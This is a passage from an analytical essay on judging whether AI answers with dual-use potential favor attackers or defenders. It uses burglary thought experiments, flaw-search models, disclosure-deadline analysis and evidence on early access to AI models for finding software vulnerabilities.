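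The chance that burglars would have found the flaw anyway is much less certain, and changing that estimate alone can reverse the verdict. The break-even point is one in seven, or about 14%, and below that the answer favors the burglars. Researchers and maintainers have reported rates for real software both above and below 14%.

| Chance that burglars find the flaw anyway | Burglaries added | Burglaries prevented | Effect of answering |
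|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% (Ablon and Bogart) | 47 | 17 | 30 more |
| 12.7% (Herr and colleagues) | 44 | 38 | 6 more |
| 30% (the judge's guess) | 35 | 90 | 55 fewer |
| 33% (Bagnall) | 33 | 100 | 67 fewer |

Nobody measured these rates on garage-door openers, and they measure different things. But a judge who relied on the 2017 studies would withhold the answer, while one who relied on Samba's experience in 2026 would give it, even if they agreed about everything else.

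The 400 can't change the sign, but it can make the sign unimportant. The security firm VulnCheck examined 1,061 flaws found with AI's help in the first half of 2026. According to CyberScoop (2026), attackers had used 14 of them, or 1.3%, about the same share as for all flaws disclosed in that period. If burglars had only a 1.3% chance of ever trying the garage doors, the gain of 55 burglaries would shrink to less than one. The cost of the repairs might then matter more than the burglaries.

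Estimates for real dangers have much wider ranges than these. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) estimated a 0.15% yearly chance that a lone attacker causes an epidemic, with a 90% range from 0.02% to 1.4%. He multiplied the number of people capable of it by the share who would try and the chance that an attempt would spread. He estimated that the yearly chance would rise to 1.0%, with a range from 0.15% to 13%, if AI systems taught people both the laboratory skills and the planning and nobody added safeguards. Six subject experts and five skilled forecasters reviewed the work, and their median estimates rose from 0.1% to 0.6%.

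Righetti and his reviewers agreed that the risk would rise, and their estimates of the increase differed by less than a factor of two. This agreement is less impressive than it looks, because he estimated only what attackers gain. He assumed that an epidemic would kill 2.5 million people in both scenarios, which leaves out any help the same AI would give to vaccine makers and hospitals. Judging the offense-defense balance requires estimating that help too, then subtracting one very uncertain number from another. Uncertainty about something that affects both sides equally, like the 400 burglaries, doesn't change which side gains more, but uncertainty about anything else might.

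### When nobody else would have found the answer

Shevlane and Dafoe use the term "Einstein case" for knowledge so difficult that only a handful of the world's best scientists could produce it. Attackers can't discover such knowledge themselves, so the Goldilocks zone has no upper limit. Even a well-funded government laboratory, which would normally work out the answer itself, gains from being given it.

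An answerer that knows more than any human would give answers of this kind all the time. It could also explain each step to a beginner, which extends the zone downward. Shevlane and Dafoe describe the two extensions as separate extremes, but an answerer could produce both at once, leaving hardly anyone outside the zone.

In the garage-door example, the chance that burglars find the flaw themselves falls to zero. As with the bicycle-lock fault that nobody would ever have noticed, the answer then prevents nothing, and it adds 50 burglaries. Repairing more openers in time would reduce that number, but only repairing all of them would bring it to zero.

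A superhuman answer can also favor defense. Suppose burglars already force these garage doors with crowbars 300 times a year, and the answer describes a cheap brace that stops them. If a third of the owners fit one, there will be 100 fewer burglaries a year. If the idea were ordinary, the judge would have to allow for the chance that some manufacturer would have thought of it next year. Here the whole gain comes from the answer. The Einstein case makes both gains and losses larger, and which side the answer favors depends largely on whether it protects defenders against something attackers can already do.

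It may also be a short-lived case, because an answerer's closest rivals are other AI systems. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (David and Gervais, 2026) gave each of three other models three attempts at each of six software flaws linked to Claude Mythos Preview, a powerful Anthropic model. Even with the right files provided, the models found the intended flaw in only 6 of 54 attempts. This suggests that weaker systems may still be unable to find what a stronger one has found.

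But one model, GPT-5.5, accounted for five of the six successes. It also came across another flaw while looking for something else, so it found three of the six flaws at least once. A patient attacker needs only one success. The attempts were also short, with a 15-minute limit on each stage. The identifier that David and Gervais list for the model they call Claude Opus 4.7 includes a May 2025 date, so their result for it may describe an older model. Several public systems may be able to find an answer by winter that nobody else could have found in the spring, so the judge has to update the estimate of p as models improve.

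### Whether "someone else will publish it" should count

An attacker could also get the knowledge anyway by reading someone else's publication. Researchers sometimes argue that their paper does no harm because another group will soon publish the same thing, or because it adds only a little to what is already public. Shevlane and Dafoe think judges should disregard both arguments, and that researchers should instead ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?"

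The garage door example shows why this is attractive. Suppose that five companies run answerers that know about the flaw, and that burglars have a 5.7% chance of finding it themselves. On average, there will be about 23 burglaries if none of the answerers answers and about 53 if any of them does. Each company reasons that burglars can get the answer from the other four, so its own answer adds nothing. All five answer, and no company counts the 30 extra burglaries.

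However, sometimes another party will publish regardless of what the five companies do. Suppose there is a sixth system that anyone can download and nobody can withdraw. Burglars learn about the flaw from it, but owners and the manufacturer don't. If the five companies still follow their rule and stay silent, there will be about 211 burglaries. If one of them answers publicly, the manufacturer can make its repairs and there will be 53, nearly 160 fewer.

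Counting a burglar's own discovery while ignoring a colleague's publication is also odd, since burglars get the knowledge either way. The best defense of the distinction is that colleagues face the same choice for the same reasons. If an argument for publishing is good enough for one of them, it is good enough for all, so each should consider what happens when everyone acts on it. That reasoning doesn't apply to people who would publish regardless, so the estimate should treat them like a burglar who finds the flaw himself.

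So Shevlane and Dafoe's argument holds only for publishers who would follow a common rule. A judge who counts someone else's publication should also be sure that it is coming soon, because withholding the knowledge prevents burglaries until someone else publishes it.

The kernel developers' rule shows that a rule for a whole field can take other people's discoveries into account. It applies to everyone who reports a flaw in the kernel, and the developers justify it on the grounds that others are finding the same flaws. Reporters still may not publicly share the code that triggers the flaw.

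An answerer that serves the public will presumably tell anyone what it tells one person who asks the same question, so its decision is already a rule. A burglar it refuses can most easily try again by asking it the same question in different words. If the answerer counted that as another way for him to get the knowledge, it could justify any answer by its own willingness to give it. The same goes for other copies of the system and for other companies' systems that reason as it does.

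An estimate of what attackers gain from an answer can fairly count sources that no rule will restrict, such as published literature and models people have already downloaded. Five of the ten models in Simecek and colleagues' test were downloadable, and one of those found 62 of the 95 flaws. Bostrom's attention hazard still applies, because drawing attention to information can increase risk even when it is already available.

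The argument that an answer adds only a little is weaker for an answerer than for a researcher, because one person can collect a whole method in an afternoon by asking for twenty answers that each supply a twentieth of it. Shevlane and Dafoe advise researchers to assess a whole line of work instead of a single paper. When OpenAI held back part of its text-writing model GPT-2 in 2019, one objection was that the model's text was too hard to direct to be useful for automated disinformation, but later research soon began to remove that limitation. Similarly, an answerer can judge a question together with the follow-up questions it invites.

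## Checking what happens when both sides learn it

The garage-door estimate concerned one flaw that the answer revealed. Many scientific answers instead teach a method that attackers and defenders can both use, such as a better way to search a program for flaws. Such an answer can still favor one side, even though both learn the same thing, because an attacker needs only one flaw that the defender has missed. Which side gains more depends on how much each already knows.

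### A model of two sides searching

Garfinkel and Dafoe model this simply with a special case of their general formula, E[S] = F(A, D). Attackers and defenders search the same software, which contains N flaws. Attackers find A of them, and defenders find D and repair them at once. The attackers' success, S, is the number of zero-days they hold, meaning flaws they found that the defenders did not.

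Garfinkel and Dafoe assume that the flaws one side finds have nothing to do with the flaws the other side finds. Each flaw the attackers find therefore has a chance of (N − D)/N of being one that the defenders missed, and the expected number of zero-days is

E[S] = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

The two "min" terms only stop either side from finding more flaws than exist. With 100 flaws and equal effort on both sides, the formula gives these results:

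| Flaws each side finds | Share of the attackers' finds that defenders missed | Expected zero-days |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 9 |
| 50 | 50% | 25 |
| 90 | 10% | 9 |
| 100 | 0% | 0 |

When each side finds ten of 100 flaws, they rarely find the same ones, so attackers can still exploit nine of their ten. More searching by both sides helps attackers until each side has found half the flaws, and then it helps defenders. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling.

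If there are only 100 flaws, even very rich attackers gain nothing once defenders have found them all. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) prove a similar result about AI developers in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*. If a measure of performance has an upper limit, a developer whose spending grows exponentially eventually loses its lead over one whose spending stays fixed, but if the measure has no limit, the lead can last forever.

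### What one answer changes

Garfinkel and Dafoe don't work out the effect of a single answer, but it follows from their formula. Suppose an answer lets each side find k more flaws, with neither side running out of flaws to find. The expected number of zero-days goes from A(N − D)/N to (A + k)(N − D − k)/N, and the difference is

change = k(N − A − D − k) / N

The answer favors attackers exactly when A + D + k is less than N.

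Suppose that attackers have found 20 of the 100 flaws, defenders have found 50, and the answer lets each side find ten more. Defenders will then have missed 40% of the flaws, so on average four of the attackers' ten new finds will be zero-days. On average, two of the defenders' ten new finds will be flaws that attackers already held, which will no longer be zero-days. Zero-days rise from 10 to 12, so the answer favors attackers.

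If defenders had already found 75, the attackers' new finds would add only 1.5 zero-days, while the defenders' new finds would still remove 2. Zero-days would fall from 5 to 4.5, so the same answer would favor defenders.

In 2005 the security researcher Eric Rescorla argued that attackers are unlikely to find the same flaw as a defender, so defenders gain little from searching and more investment on both sides strongly favors attackers. The formula supports his conclusion when both sides have found few of the flaws, but not once they have found most of them.

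An answer that names specific flaws can be safer than one that teaches a method for finding them, even though it looks more dangerous because it is more specific. If the answer named ten flaws that defenders had missed, defenders could repair them, and attackers would gain nothing by learning of them. If attackers had already found 20 flaws and defenders 50, zero-days would fall from 10 to 8. This holds only if defenders make the repairs before attackers can act.

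The two sides may also gain unequally. If attackers find a more flaws and defenders find d more, the change is (a(N − D − d) − dA)/N. In the case where attackers have already found 20 flaws and defenders 50, defenders would need to find about 17 more to offset ten new finds by attackers. In the case where defenders have already found 75, they would need only about eight more.

### Where the pattern holds and where it fails

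Garfinkel and Dafoe give four conditions that together are enough to produce offensive-then-defensive scaling in any conflict where an attacker can choose among many points to attack:

- Local defense superiority: an attack fails at any point that the defender has covered as fully as possible.
- Gap exploitation: at some lower level of investment, attackers are likely to have at least one point that they cover much better than the defender does.
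- Defensive saturation: with enough investment, the defender can cover every point fully.
- Aggregative success: the attack as a whole fails if it fails at every point, and gets somewhere if it succeeds at even one.

Their model of a ground invasion meets all four. A border has ten points where an attacker might break through, and each point has room for one unit of troops. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so he spreads his army evenly, while the attacker concentrates hers and loses two soldiers for every defender she overcomes. If each army has one unit, 0.8 of a unit gets through. With three units each, 1.2 get through. With five units each, nobody does, because the defender has half a unit at every point, which is enough to stop a full unit.

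Garfinkel and Dafoe think the Maginot Line, France's fortifications on its eastern border, shows the same effect. The line didn't cover the Belgian border, and Germany exploited that gap. Cost seems to have been a significant reason for it. They find it plausible that the defense would have done notably better if both sides had spent twice as much.

Missile attacks on a warship are probably an exception to the pattern. Suppose each interceptor has an 80% chance of stopping the missile it is aimed at, and half the missiles that get past would hit the ship. If each side fires ten, one missile hits the ship on average. If each fires 100, ten do. Larger numbers keep helping the attacker unless the defender can fill every path to the ship, and Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt it can, because interceptors would get in each other's way.

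Drone swarms look similar, but defending drones might coordinate closely, hover in place and each deal with several attackers in turn. They might also saturate the air around a target. Garfinkel and Dafoe call the pattern plausible for drone swarms but far from certain.

The uranium research of the 1960s fails a different condition, local defense superiority. Neither India nor Pakistan had a defense that could stop a bomb at even one city, so it would not have mattered how much both countries learned.

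Garfinkel and Dafoe leave phishing, terrorism and attacks with pathogens for later work, so a judge assessing a question about one of these should not assume that defenders will eventually benefit if both sides learn enough. Someone first has to show that defenders could cover nearly every way of attacking.

### Do the two sides find different flaws?

The result for software depends on the assumption that the two sides find flaws independently. Garfinkel and Dafoe found that defenders do better if both sides tend to find the same flaws. They thought automated tools might lead to this kind of overlap, and suggested collecting data on how much the findings of different tools overlap.

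Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) provide such data in *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* They gave eight AI models 265 real changes to widely used software, each containing a known flaw, and asked the models to review them without hinting at what was wrong. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol found 202 of the flaws, and its older GPT-5.6 Sol found 148.

Suppose defenders use the newer model and attackers the older one. If the two models' finds were independent, attackers would have about 35 zero-days (148 × 63/265). They would actually have only four, the flaws that the older model found and the newer one missed. If the two sides swap models, the same formula predicts 89 zero-days for attackers, but the actual number is 58.

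| Defenders use | Attackers use | Zero-days if finds were unrelated | Zero-days in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Sol | 89 | 58 |

So the assumption makes attackers look stronger than they are, especially when defenders have the better tool. But these two models come from the same company, and each reviewed every change only once. Models from different companies miss somewhat different flaws. In the tests by Simecek and colleagues, one attempt by each of four leading models would find 68 of the 95 flaws on average, compared with 65 for four attempts by the best model alone.

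Some flaws are also hard for every tool. All eight models missed the same 23 of the 265 flaws, while independent searches with the same success rates would together have missed fewer than one. Simecek and colleagues found that when ten models first prepared a briefing on the code, all ten found the same 21 flaws and none found another 11.

A flaw that neither side can find doesn't matter for now, so N should count only the flaws within reach. Suppose only 60 of the 100 flaws are within reach, and attackers have found 20 of them and defenders 50. An answer that lets each side find ten more now favors defenders, because they will have found all 60 and the attackers' three or so zero-days will disappear. The same answer favored attackers when all 100 flaws were within reach.

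But tools keep getting better at finding flaws. Anthropic's Defending Code, a program that directs a model through a security review, ran Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 of the 23 flaws that every model had missed and found six. WeLiveSecurity (2026) describes a team at Arizona State University that used older GPT models to find about 300 flaws in the Linux kernel. The team found about 600 after improving how the models worked, and about 1,000 after training them on past flaws. A judge who assumed the first 300 were nearly all the flaws would have concluded much too early that more searching favored defense.

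### Do new flaws keep arriving, and do repairs keep up?

Garfinkel and Dafoe also assume that nobody adds flaws while the two sides search, and whether defenders can ever finish depends on this assumption. Majumdar and Chavan (2026) study attacks on AI systems in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*. They prove that defenders of a finite system will eventually cover every attack if each uncovered attack keeps at least some minimum chance of being found in every round of testing, repairs work, and later changes don't undo the repairs. With 100 possible attacks and a 10% chance of finding each one per round, 93 rounds are enough to be 99% sure of having covered them all.

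If the system keeps growing, defenders may still eventually cover each attack, but at any moment there can be others they haven't covered.

Adding even a few flaws can change which side the answer favors. In the example with 20 and 75 flaws found out of 100, the answer slightly favored defenders. If an update brings the total to 110 before anyone uses the answer, using the answer raises zero-days from about 6.4 to 6.8, which favors attackers.

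Equal help to attackers and defenders can still cancel out if new flaws arrive steadily. *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) models this case, with defenders continually removing flaws. In the model, the long-run number of open flaws stays the same if AI speeds up both attack and defense fourfold, but rises substantially if AI speeds up only attack. So the judge has to ask whether a program's flaws are mostly new or mostly an old stock that both sides are working through.

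Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* announced that a single release of the Firefox browser fixed 271 flaws found by an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. Mozilla thinks it is working through a stock of old flaws. It says that attackers have had the advantage until now, but that "the defects are finite" and defenders can finally find them all. In a footnote, it adds that AI-written code could become too complex for people to understand, and that bugs might then grow more complex at least as fast as tools get better at finding them.

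Aas (2026), who works on software security, is more cautious. He guesses that projects with enough money and motivation might remove as much as 95% of their existing flaws by the end of 2026, but he points out that any change, even a repair, can add a flaw. Both may be right about Firefox, since removing decades of old flaws would be a large gain even if a few new ones keep appearing.

Repairs also take time, so D should count only the flaws defenders have repaired, not all the ones they know about. If the answer lets both sides find ten more flaws but defenders repair only five, zero-days in the example with 20 and 75 rise from 5 to 6 instead of falling to 4.5. This is a realistic worry, because the Arizona team found flaws faster than it could report them. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (Faghani, 2026) uses a model to show that once valid reports arrive faster than an organization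 can repair flaws, the backlog keeps growing and further discoveries can increase the organization's risk.

### Verdicts that expire

Even if every assumption held, a verdict would go out of date. Suppose there are again 100 flaws, and an answerer gives five answers, one after another, each letting both sides find ten more flaws.

| Answer | Attackers had found | Defenders had found | Zero-days before | Zero-days after | Favors |
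|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20 | 50 | 10 | 12 | Attackers |
| Second | 30 | 60 | 12 | 12 | Neither |
| Third | 40 | 70 | 12 | 10 | Defenders |
| Fourth | 50 | 80 | 10 | 6 | Defenders |
| Fifth | 60 | 90 | 6 | 0 | Defenders |

All five answers help both sides equally, but their effects differ because of what people knew beforehand. It doesn't matter whether that knowledge came from the answerer or from other people's research. A judge would be right to withhold the first answer, but wrong to withhold the same kind of answer after both sides had found 20 more flaws on their own.

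The table also shows a problem with judging answers one at a time. A judge who rejects the first answer because it adds two zero-days may never get to the fifth, even though the five together remove all ten. But an answerer that gives the first and then stops leaves people worse off than if it had said nothing. Even if it gives all five, attackers have more zero-days to use than before while the series is under way.

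A judge can estimate how long a verdict will hold. In the first row, attackers and defenders have found 70 flaws between them, counting a flaw twice if both have found it. The answer stops favoring attackers when that total reaches 90. If the total grows by ten a month, that will take about two months, after which someone has to judge again with new numbers.

The Linux kernel developers changed a judgment for this kind of reason when they began treating flaws found with AI as public. Tom's Hardware explains that people had been sending these flaws to a private list, where they couldn't see what others had already reported, so maintainers spent their time pointing them to fixes that were weeks old.

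A verdict also holds for only some software. Aas expects that most projects without the means and motivation for a thorough search will be extremely vulnerable. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* similarly criticizes the scaling argument for assuming that defenders respond to risk by investing, when many organizations don't.

Suppose a neglected program also has 100 flaws, of which attackers have found 20 and its one maintainer has found five. If only the attackers use the new method, zero-days rise from 19 to 28.5. The same answer removes only half a zero-day from the well-defended program where defenders have found 75, so if all programs matter equally, it would take 19 like that to offset one neglected program. Unless the answerer can control who receives the answer, teaching a general method to Firefox's developers also teaches it to people who attack neglected programs.

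N, the total number of flaws, is the number a judge is least likely to know. A judge can estimate it the way biologists count fish in a lake. They catch some, mark and release them, and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. If one search finds 50 flaws, another finds 20, and ten are the same, the estimate is 50 × 20/10, or 100 flaws. This works only if the searches are unrelated. In Yang and colleagues' test, two OpenAI models both found 144 of the same flaws, and the method gives an estimate of about 208, when the true number was 265. An estimate that is too low makes defenders look closer to finishing than they are.

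## Working out who can use the answer first

In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, defenders can repair every flaw as soon as they find it, and the garage-door estimate assumed that the manufacturer could reach three quarters of the openers before burglars acted. In practice, attackers and defenders race to use an answer, and one side may need much longer than the other even if both learn it at the same moment.

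### From an answer to an effect

An attacker who learns of a software flaw can strike once they have a working exploit. A defender has to build a repair, test it, ship it and wait for people to install it. Testing takes time because a bad repair can break software that thousands of businesses depend on, whereas an attacker whose exploit fails can usually try again.

Attackers can study a released repair and use it to build an attack before everyone has installed it. Releasing the repair therefore protects people who install it promptly, but it can leave everyone else in more danger than before.

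A judge therefore needs to know which step an answer speeds up, and for whom.

| What the answer explains | Step it speeds up for attackers | Step it speeds up for defenders |
|---|---|---|
| Where a flaw is | Finding it | Finding it |
| How to exploit a known flaw | Building a working method | Checking that a repair really stops the attack |
| How to write a repair | None, unless the repair reveals the flaw | Building the repair |
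| How to check that a repair breaks nothing else | None | Testing the repair |
| How to get people to install repairs | None | Adoption |

Attackers and defenders both have to find a flaw before they can exploit or fix it, so answers that show where flaws are can help both. But they do little for defenders who already have more reports than they can handle, such as the maintainers of curl.

### How long to keep a flaw quiet

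Researchers who find a flaw in a company's software often tell the company first and publish later, which gives defenders a lead. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models how long that lead should be. In the model, a public body sets a protected period, and the company decides when to release its repair. The company typically takes longer than is best for society, so the public body should shorten the period to speed up the repair.

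The best deadline therefore gives the company enough time to finish, but not so much that it puts off starting. According to *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026), the industry settled on 90 days, with a possible 30-day extension.

Suppose a researcher tells the garage-door manufacturer about the flaw in its openers. The manufacturer could finish a repair in 30 days, but it finishes just before its deadline if it has one, and after 200 days if it doesn't. For simplicity, suppose the repair reaches every opener at once. Burglars commit one burglary a day from the day they learn of the flaw until the repair arrives. Until someone publishes the flaw, the burglars have some chance each day of finding it themselves.

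| When the researcher publishes | Burglaries if burglars have a 0.2% chance a day | Burglaries if they have a 5% chance a day |
|---|---|---|
| At once | 30 | 30 |
| After 30 days | 1 | 15 |
| After 90 days | 8 | 71 |
| Never | 35 | 181 |

A 30-day deadline is best in both columns. A 90-day deadline also works well if burglars seldom find the flaw themselves. If they find it quickly, a 90-day deadline is more than twice as bad as publishing at once, because it mostly lets the manufacturer wait while burglars are already using the flaw.

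Landolt and colleagues give three conditions for a protected period to work:

- attackers don't already know about the flaw;
- the company can repair it before attackers find it on their own;
- attackers need longer to turn the repair into an attack than users need to install it.

They think AI is weakening all three. The kernel maintainers reported that different people now find the same flaw at about the same time. Turning a repair into a working attack now takes hours instead of days or weeks, and nobody can install a repair on millions of machines that quickly unless the machines update themselves.

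Arora and colleagues also found that a longer protected period doesn't always produce a better repair. If some users can protect themselves without the repair, for instance by unplugging the opener, the period should be shorter still. But these workarounds can increase the total harm, because they can leave people who can't use them worse off. In the garage example, burglars might concentrate on the garages whose openers are still plugged in.

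In Canann's model, from *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* (2019), disclosing a flaw can be the best policy only if searching for zero-days requires few resources. If it requires many, the attacker may have no attack until someone discloses a flaw. The verdict in the garage-door estimate likewise depended on the chance that burglars would find the flaw anyway.

### A lead over attackers, or better tools for everyone?

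A protected period works for a single flaw. A general method for finding and exploiting flaws is harder to handle, and so is a powerful AI model, because either one speeds up attackers and defenders on every flaw at once. Landolt and colleagues built a three-player game to work out how a company should release such a model.

The company moves first. It can release its new model to everyone, give it to the defender and let the attacker have it some weeks later, or keep it from both. The attacker and the defender then compete for 48 weekly rounds over up to three flaws. Each week, both attempt one step on one flaw, with a chance of success that depends on which model they have. Once the attacker has a working method, he can strike every week, and the damage is proportional to the share of users who haven't installed a repair. Users take nine weeks to install one, a figure taken from industry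 data, and AI doesn't make them faster.

Landolt and colleagues solve the game backward. They find the best moves for the last week, use those to find the best moves for the week before, and continue to the start. The company then chooses the release that leaves the defender best off, after subtracting a penalty for every week it holds the model back.

They assume that each player can see how far the other has got, that the attacker gains exactly what the defender loses, and that the game ends on a known date. Seeing the attacker's progress makes the defender stronger than a real one. But the game's attacker cares only about damage, while real attackers also consider their costs and so attack less.

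Nobody has measured the weekly chances of success, so Landolt and colleagues had GPT-5.1 play five experts, including a malware specialist and a compliance officer, and estimate them from published test results. The simulated panel gave an attacker using Claude Mythos Preview a 31% chance each week of finding a given flaw and, once it was found, a 26% chance each week of turning it into a working attack. The attacker would need about seven weeks on average (1/0.31 + 1/0.26). The defender has the same chance of finding the flaw, then a 31% weekly chance of writing a repair and a 37% weekly chance of testing it successfully. With another week to ship the repair, the defender would need about ten weeks on average.

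The table shows these averages for a single flaw, next to the results of the full game. A loss of 1 is roughly the damage from one week of attacks on an unrepaired flaw.

| Who has which model | Attacker has a working method | Defender ships the repair | Defender's loss | Attack frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both have GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model | Week 39 | Week 35 | 13.8 | 0.27 |
| Both have Claude Mythos Preview | Week 7 | Week 10 | 13.2 | 0.34 |
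| Defender has Mythos Preview, attacker has the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 | Week 12 | Week 10 | 9.5 | 0.26 |

Giving both sides much better tools made attacks more frequent and barely changed the defender's loss. Landolt and colleagues call this a Red Queen's race, after the Lewis Carroll character who has to keep running to stay in the same place. Giving better tools only to the defender cut the loss by more than a quarter.

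The loss didn't grow, even though the defender ships first on average with GPT-4o and second with Mythos Preview. This is probably because finishing times vary more with the slower model. An attacker who happens to finish early with GPT-4o can keep attacking for months before the defender ships a repair, while one who finishes first with Mythos Preview has only a few weeks.

A lead unsurprisingly helps the defender, because slowing the attacker can't hurt the defender when one side's gain is the other's loss. The more interesting result is that a higher shared level does so little. This result depends on users taking nine weeks to install a repair, whatever tools anyone has. If the company could update every machine overnight, faster tools on both sides would probably help the defender more. A judge who wants to use the result should therefore first find out how quickly people will adopt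 a fix.

The result also depends on the estimated chances. Landolt and colleagues varied them within the range of the panel's disagreement, and giving defenders the model first remained the best choice in 80% to 95% of trials. But all five experts on the panel were the same model, so they probably share its mistakes. The defender's chances of testing and writing repairs affected the outcome most, so an answer that helps people test repairs may help defenders more than one that helps them find flaws.

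The length of the lead is much less certain. For the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, the company's best lead in the game is 12 weeks if there is one flaw and 24 if there are two. Both figures depend on the cost of delay. Landolt and colleagues had no data on that cost, so they set it within the range where the best lead is of intermediate length.

They also assume that attackers stay one model behind until the company lets them catch up, but attackers may not have to wait if the company has rivals. The UK AI Security Institute found that two leading Chinese models performed about as well on hacking tasks as American models released four to seven months earlier. A 24-week lead is about five and a half months, so attackers with access to a rival's model might catch up before it ended.

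### What happened when a few firms got a model first

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected organizations early access to Claude Mythos Preview so they could find and fix flaws in their own and open-source software. The twelve launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and IBM joined in May. Independent researchers who look for flaws in these companies' products didn't get access. Neither did Chinese companies, which Anthropic had already barred from all its models.

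Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, used the exclusion of Chinese firms to estimate the effect of access. The study counts the flaws that 13 Glasswing firms and 267 Chinese firms disclosed each month from October 2025 to September 2026, and compares how much each group's count changed after the launch. Comparing changes removes permanent differences, such as the much larger size of the American firms, but assumes that disclosures in both groups would otherwise have grown at the same rate. As a check, Mosk repeated the analysis as if the program had started a year earlier and found no effect.

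Glasswing firms more than doubled their disclosures relative to the Chinese firms. The average firm had disclosed about 29 flaws a month, and Mosk attributes about 36 more a month to the access. Disclosures of high-impact flaws rose the most, to about two and a half times their earlier level. Disclosed flaws found by a firm's own teams rose from about 4 a month to 32, while reports from outsiders roughly tripled.

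The increase is much smaller, about 40%, when Mosk compares the Glasswing firms with 26 large firms outside China. That comparison ends in May 2026 because some of the 26 may have gained access when Anthropic expanded the program in June. The gap with the Chinese firms was also smaller in the first two months, so the shorter period may explain much of why this estimate is lower.

The disclosures could have helped attackers, since anyone can read them. Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of the Glasswing firms' flaws within a month of disclosure. After it, that share fell by 0.9 percentage points, or about two thirds, relative to the Chinese firms.

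But a falling share doesn't mean fewer attacks. Thirteen firms each disclosed 29 flaws a month, about 380 in total, and attackers exploited about 6.5 of those within three months, or 1.7%. If the firms disclose 470 more a month and attackers still exploit 6.5, the share drops to 0.8% although nobody is any safer. The number of exploited flaws did stay about the same, and Mosk attributes the falling share to this dilution. The data are too thin to rule out a moderate rise or fall in that number. In Mosk's main comparison window, attackers exploited 59 of the Glasswing firms' flaws within three months and eight of the Chinese firms'. Mosk calls the decline "suggestive rather than established".

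The extra disclosures seem to have done little harm. Mosk found no sign that attackers used the additional flaws in the first three months, even though a standard scoring system rated them just as likely to attract attacks as the old ones. People had also published working attack code for about the same share of them as for the large firms outside China.

It is harder to show that the early access prevented attacks. Defenders gain from removing a flaw only if attackers would otherwise have found and used it. Most of the zero-days that attackers used between April and September 2026 had been developed before the launch, so any benefit should appear later. There are also only about four such cases a month among the Glasswing firms, so even a large fall would be hard to detect in half a year.

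Defenders outside the program may also have benefited. After the launch, outside researchers who had worked only on the Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there and about two and a half times as many in the code of other firms outside China. Mosk interprets this as researchers moving to code where they had no AI-equipped competitor, but notes that part of the decline may have begun before the launch.

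The study has important limits. Anthropic chose the firms, which are among the richest and most capable defenders in the world. Chinese firms disclose flaws under different rules. Mosk could see whether a company released a repair but not whether users installed it, so the study doesn't measure the last and often slowest step.

Mosk's figures also cover only disclosed flaws, so they would miss a backlog of undisclosed flaws awaiting repair. The Glasswing firms didn't take longer to repair the flaws that outsiders reported through one large program. But Anthropic said its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws within a month, most of them still undisclosed, compared with the roughly 470 extra disclosures a month.

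There is some evidence of such a backlog. In June, the security expert Bruce Schneier complained in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security, 2026) that almost none of the flaws had a patch and that Anthropic wouldn't release details. Five months into the program, VulnCheck, which considers AI tools very valuable for finding flaws, compared Anthropic's claims about the program with the company's published data. It found many discrepancies, and the data still covered only a small fraction of the findings, so the size of any backlog is hard to judge from outside.

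Schneier's complaint and Mosk's results can both be right, because the same lead helps a defender much more if they can use it. Mosk studied large companies that repair their own products, and some of them became much faster. Anthropic reported in May that one release from Palo Alto Networks, a security company, had more than five times the usual number of patches. But Anthropic has also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, many of which probably have few people to write repairs.

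All this evidence concerns access to a model, the closest measured case to releasing an answer. Anthropic can keep a model on its own computers and withdraw access from a partner who misuses it. An answer is text, so the lead ends once any recipient passes it on. Still, a short lead may be enough for an answer about one flaw, which needs only one repair, whereas a model finds its users new flaws every day.

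### When defenders need longer than a few weeks

Delaying a release helps only if defenders can fix something in the meantime. In June 2026 the White House set up a voluntary process that lets the federal government examine powerful AI models for up to 30 days before their release. Trump, Groff-Vindman and Cummings (2026), in *The time window before biological AI spreads*, think this period is useful for software but poorly suited to biology, where assessing a model's risks may take weeks or months.

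For biology, they suggest using the time to update the screening of DNA orders, check that diagnostic tests work and hold public-health exercises. As an example of early warning helping, they cite researchers who showed that AI protein-design tools could get past some screening of DNA orders, and that the screening could improve if its developers had warning and a way to test it.

Trump and colleagues want such a delay to end when defenders have finished specified work, not after a fixed number of days. This would suit tasks of unknown length, but it removes the pressure of a deadline. If Arora and colleagues are right that companies tend to take too long, a delay with no end date could encourage the same behavior. Trump and colleagues also recognize that a company might use the delay to keep out competitors, and they ask for written release criteria and a public account of what changed.

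Choosing who gets an answer first is also harder in biology. Glasswing could start with a few companies whose software runs on most computers. The people who would respond to an outbreak work in hospitals, laboratories and health agencies around the world. Trump and colleagues warn that a small group of trusted partners would leave out much of the expertise, but a larger group makes leaks more likely. An answerer could restrict access to an answer in several ways, but none shortens the time a hospital needs to act on it.

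### Changing the order of whole technologies

If defenders need years, a few months' lead on one answer won't be enough, and it may be better to change the order in which technologies arrive. This is the idea behind differential technology development. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues distinguish four kinds of technology by their effect on a risk.

| Kind of technology | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
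| Risk-increasing | Causes harm, or could cause a catastrophe | Coal power stations |
| Safety | Modifies the risky technology so that it does less harm | Equipment that captures carbon at the chimney |
| Defensive | Reduces the harm without changing the risky technology | Sea walls |
| Substitute | Provides similar benefits with less risk | Wind farms |

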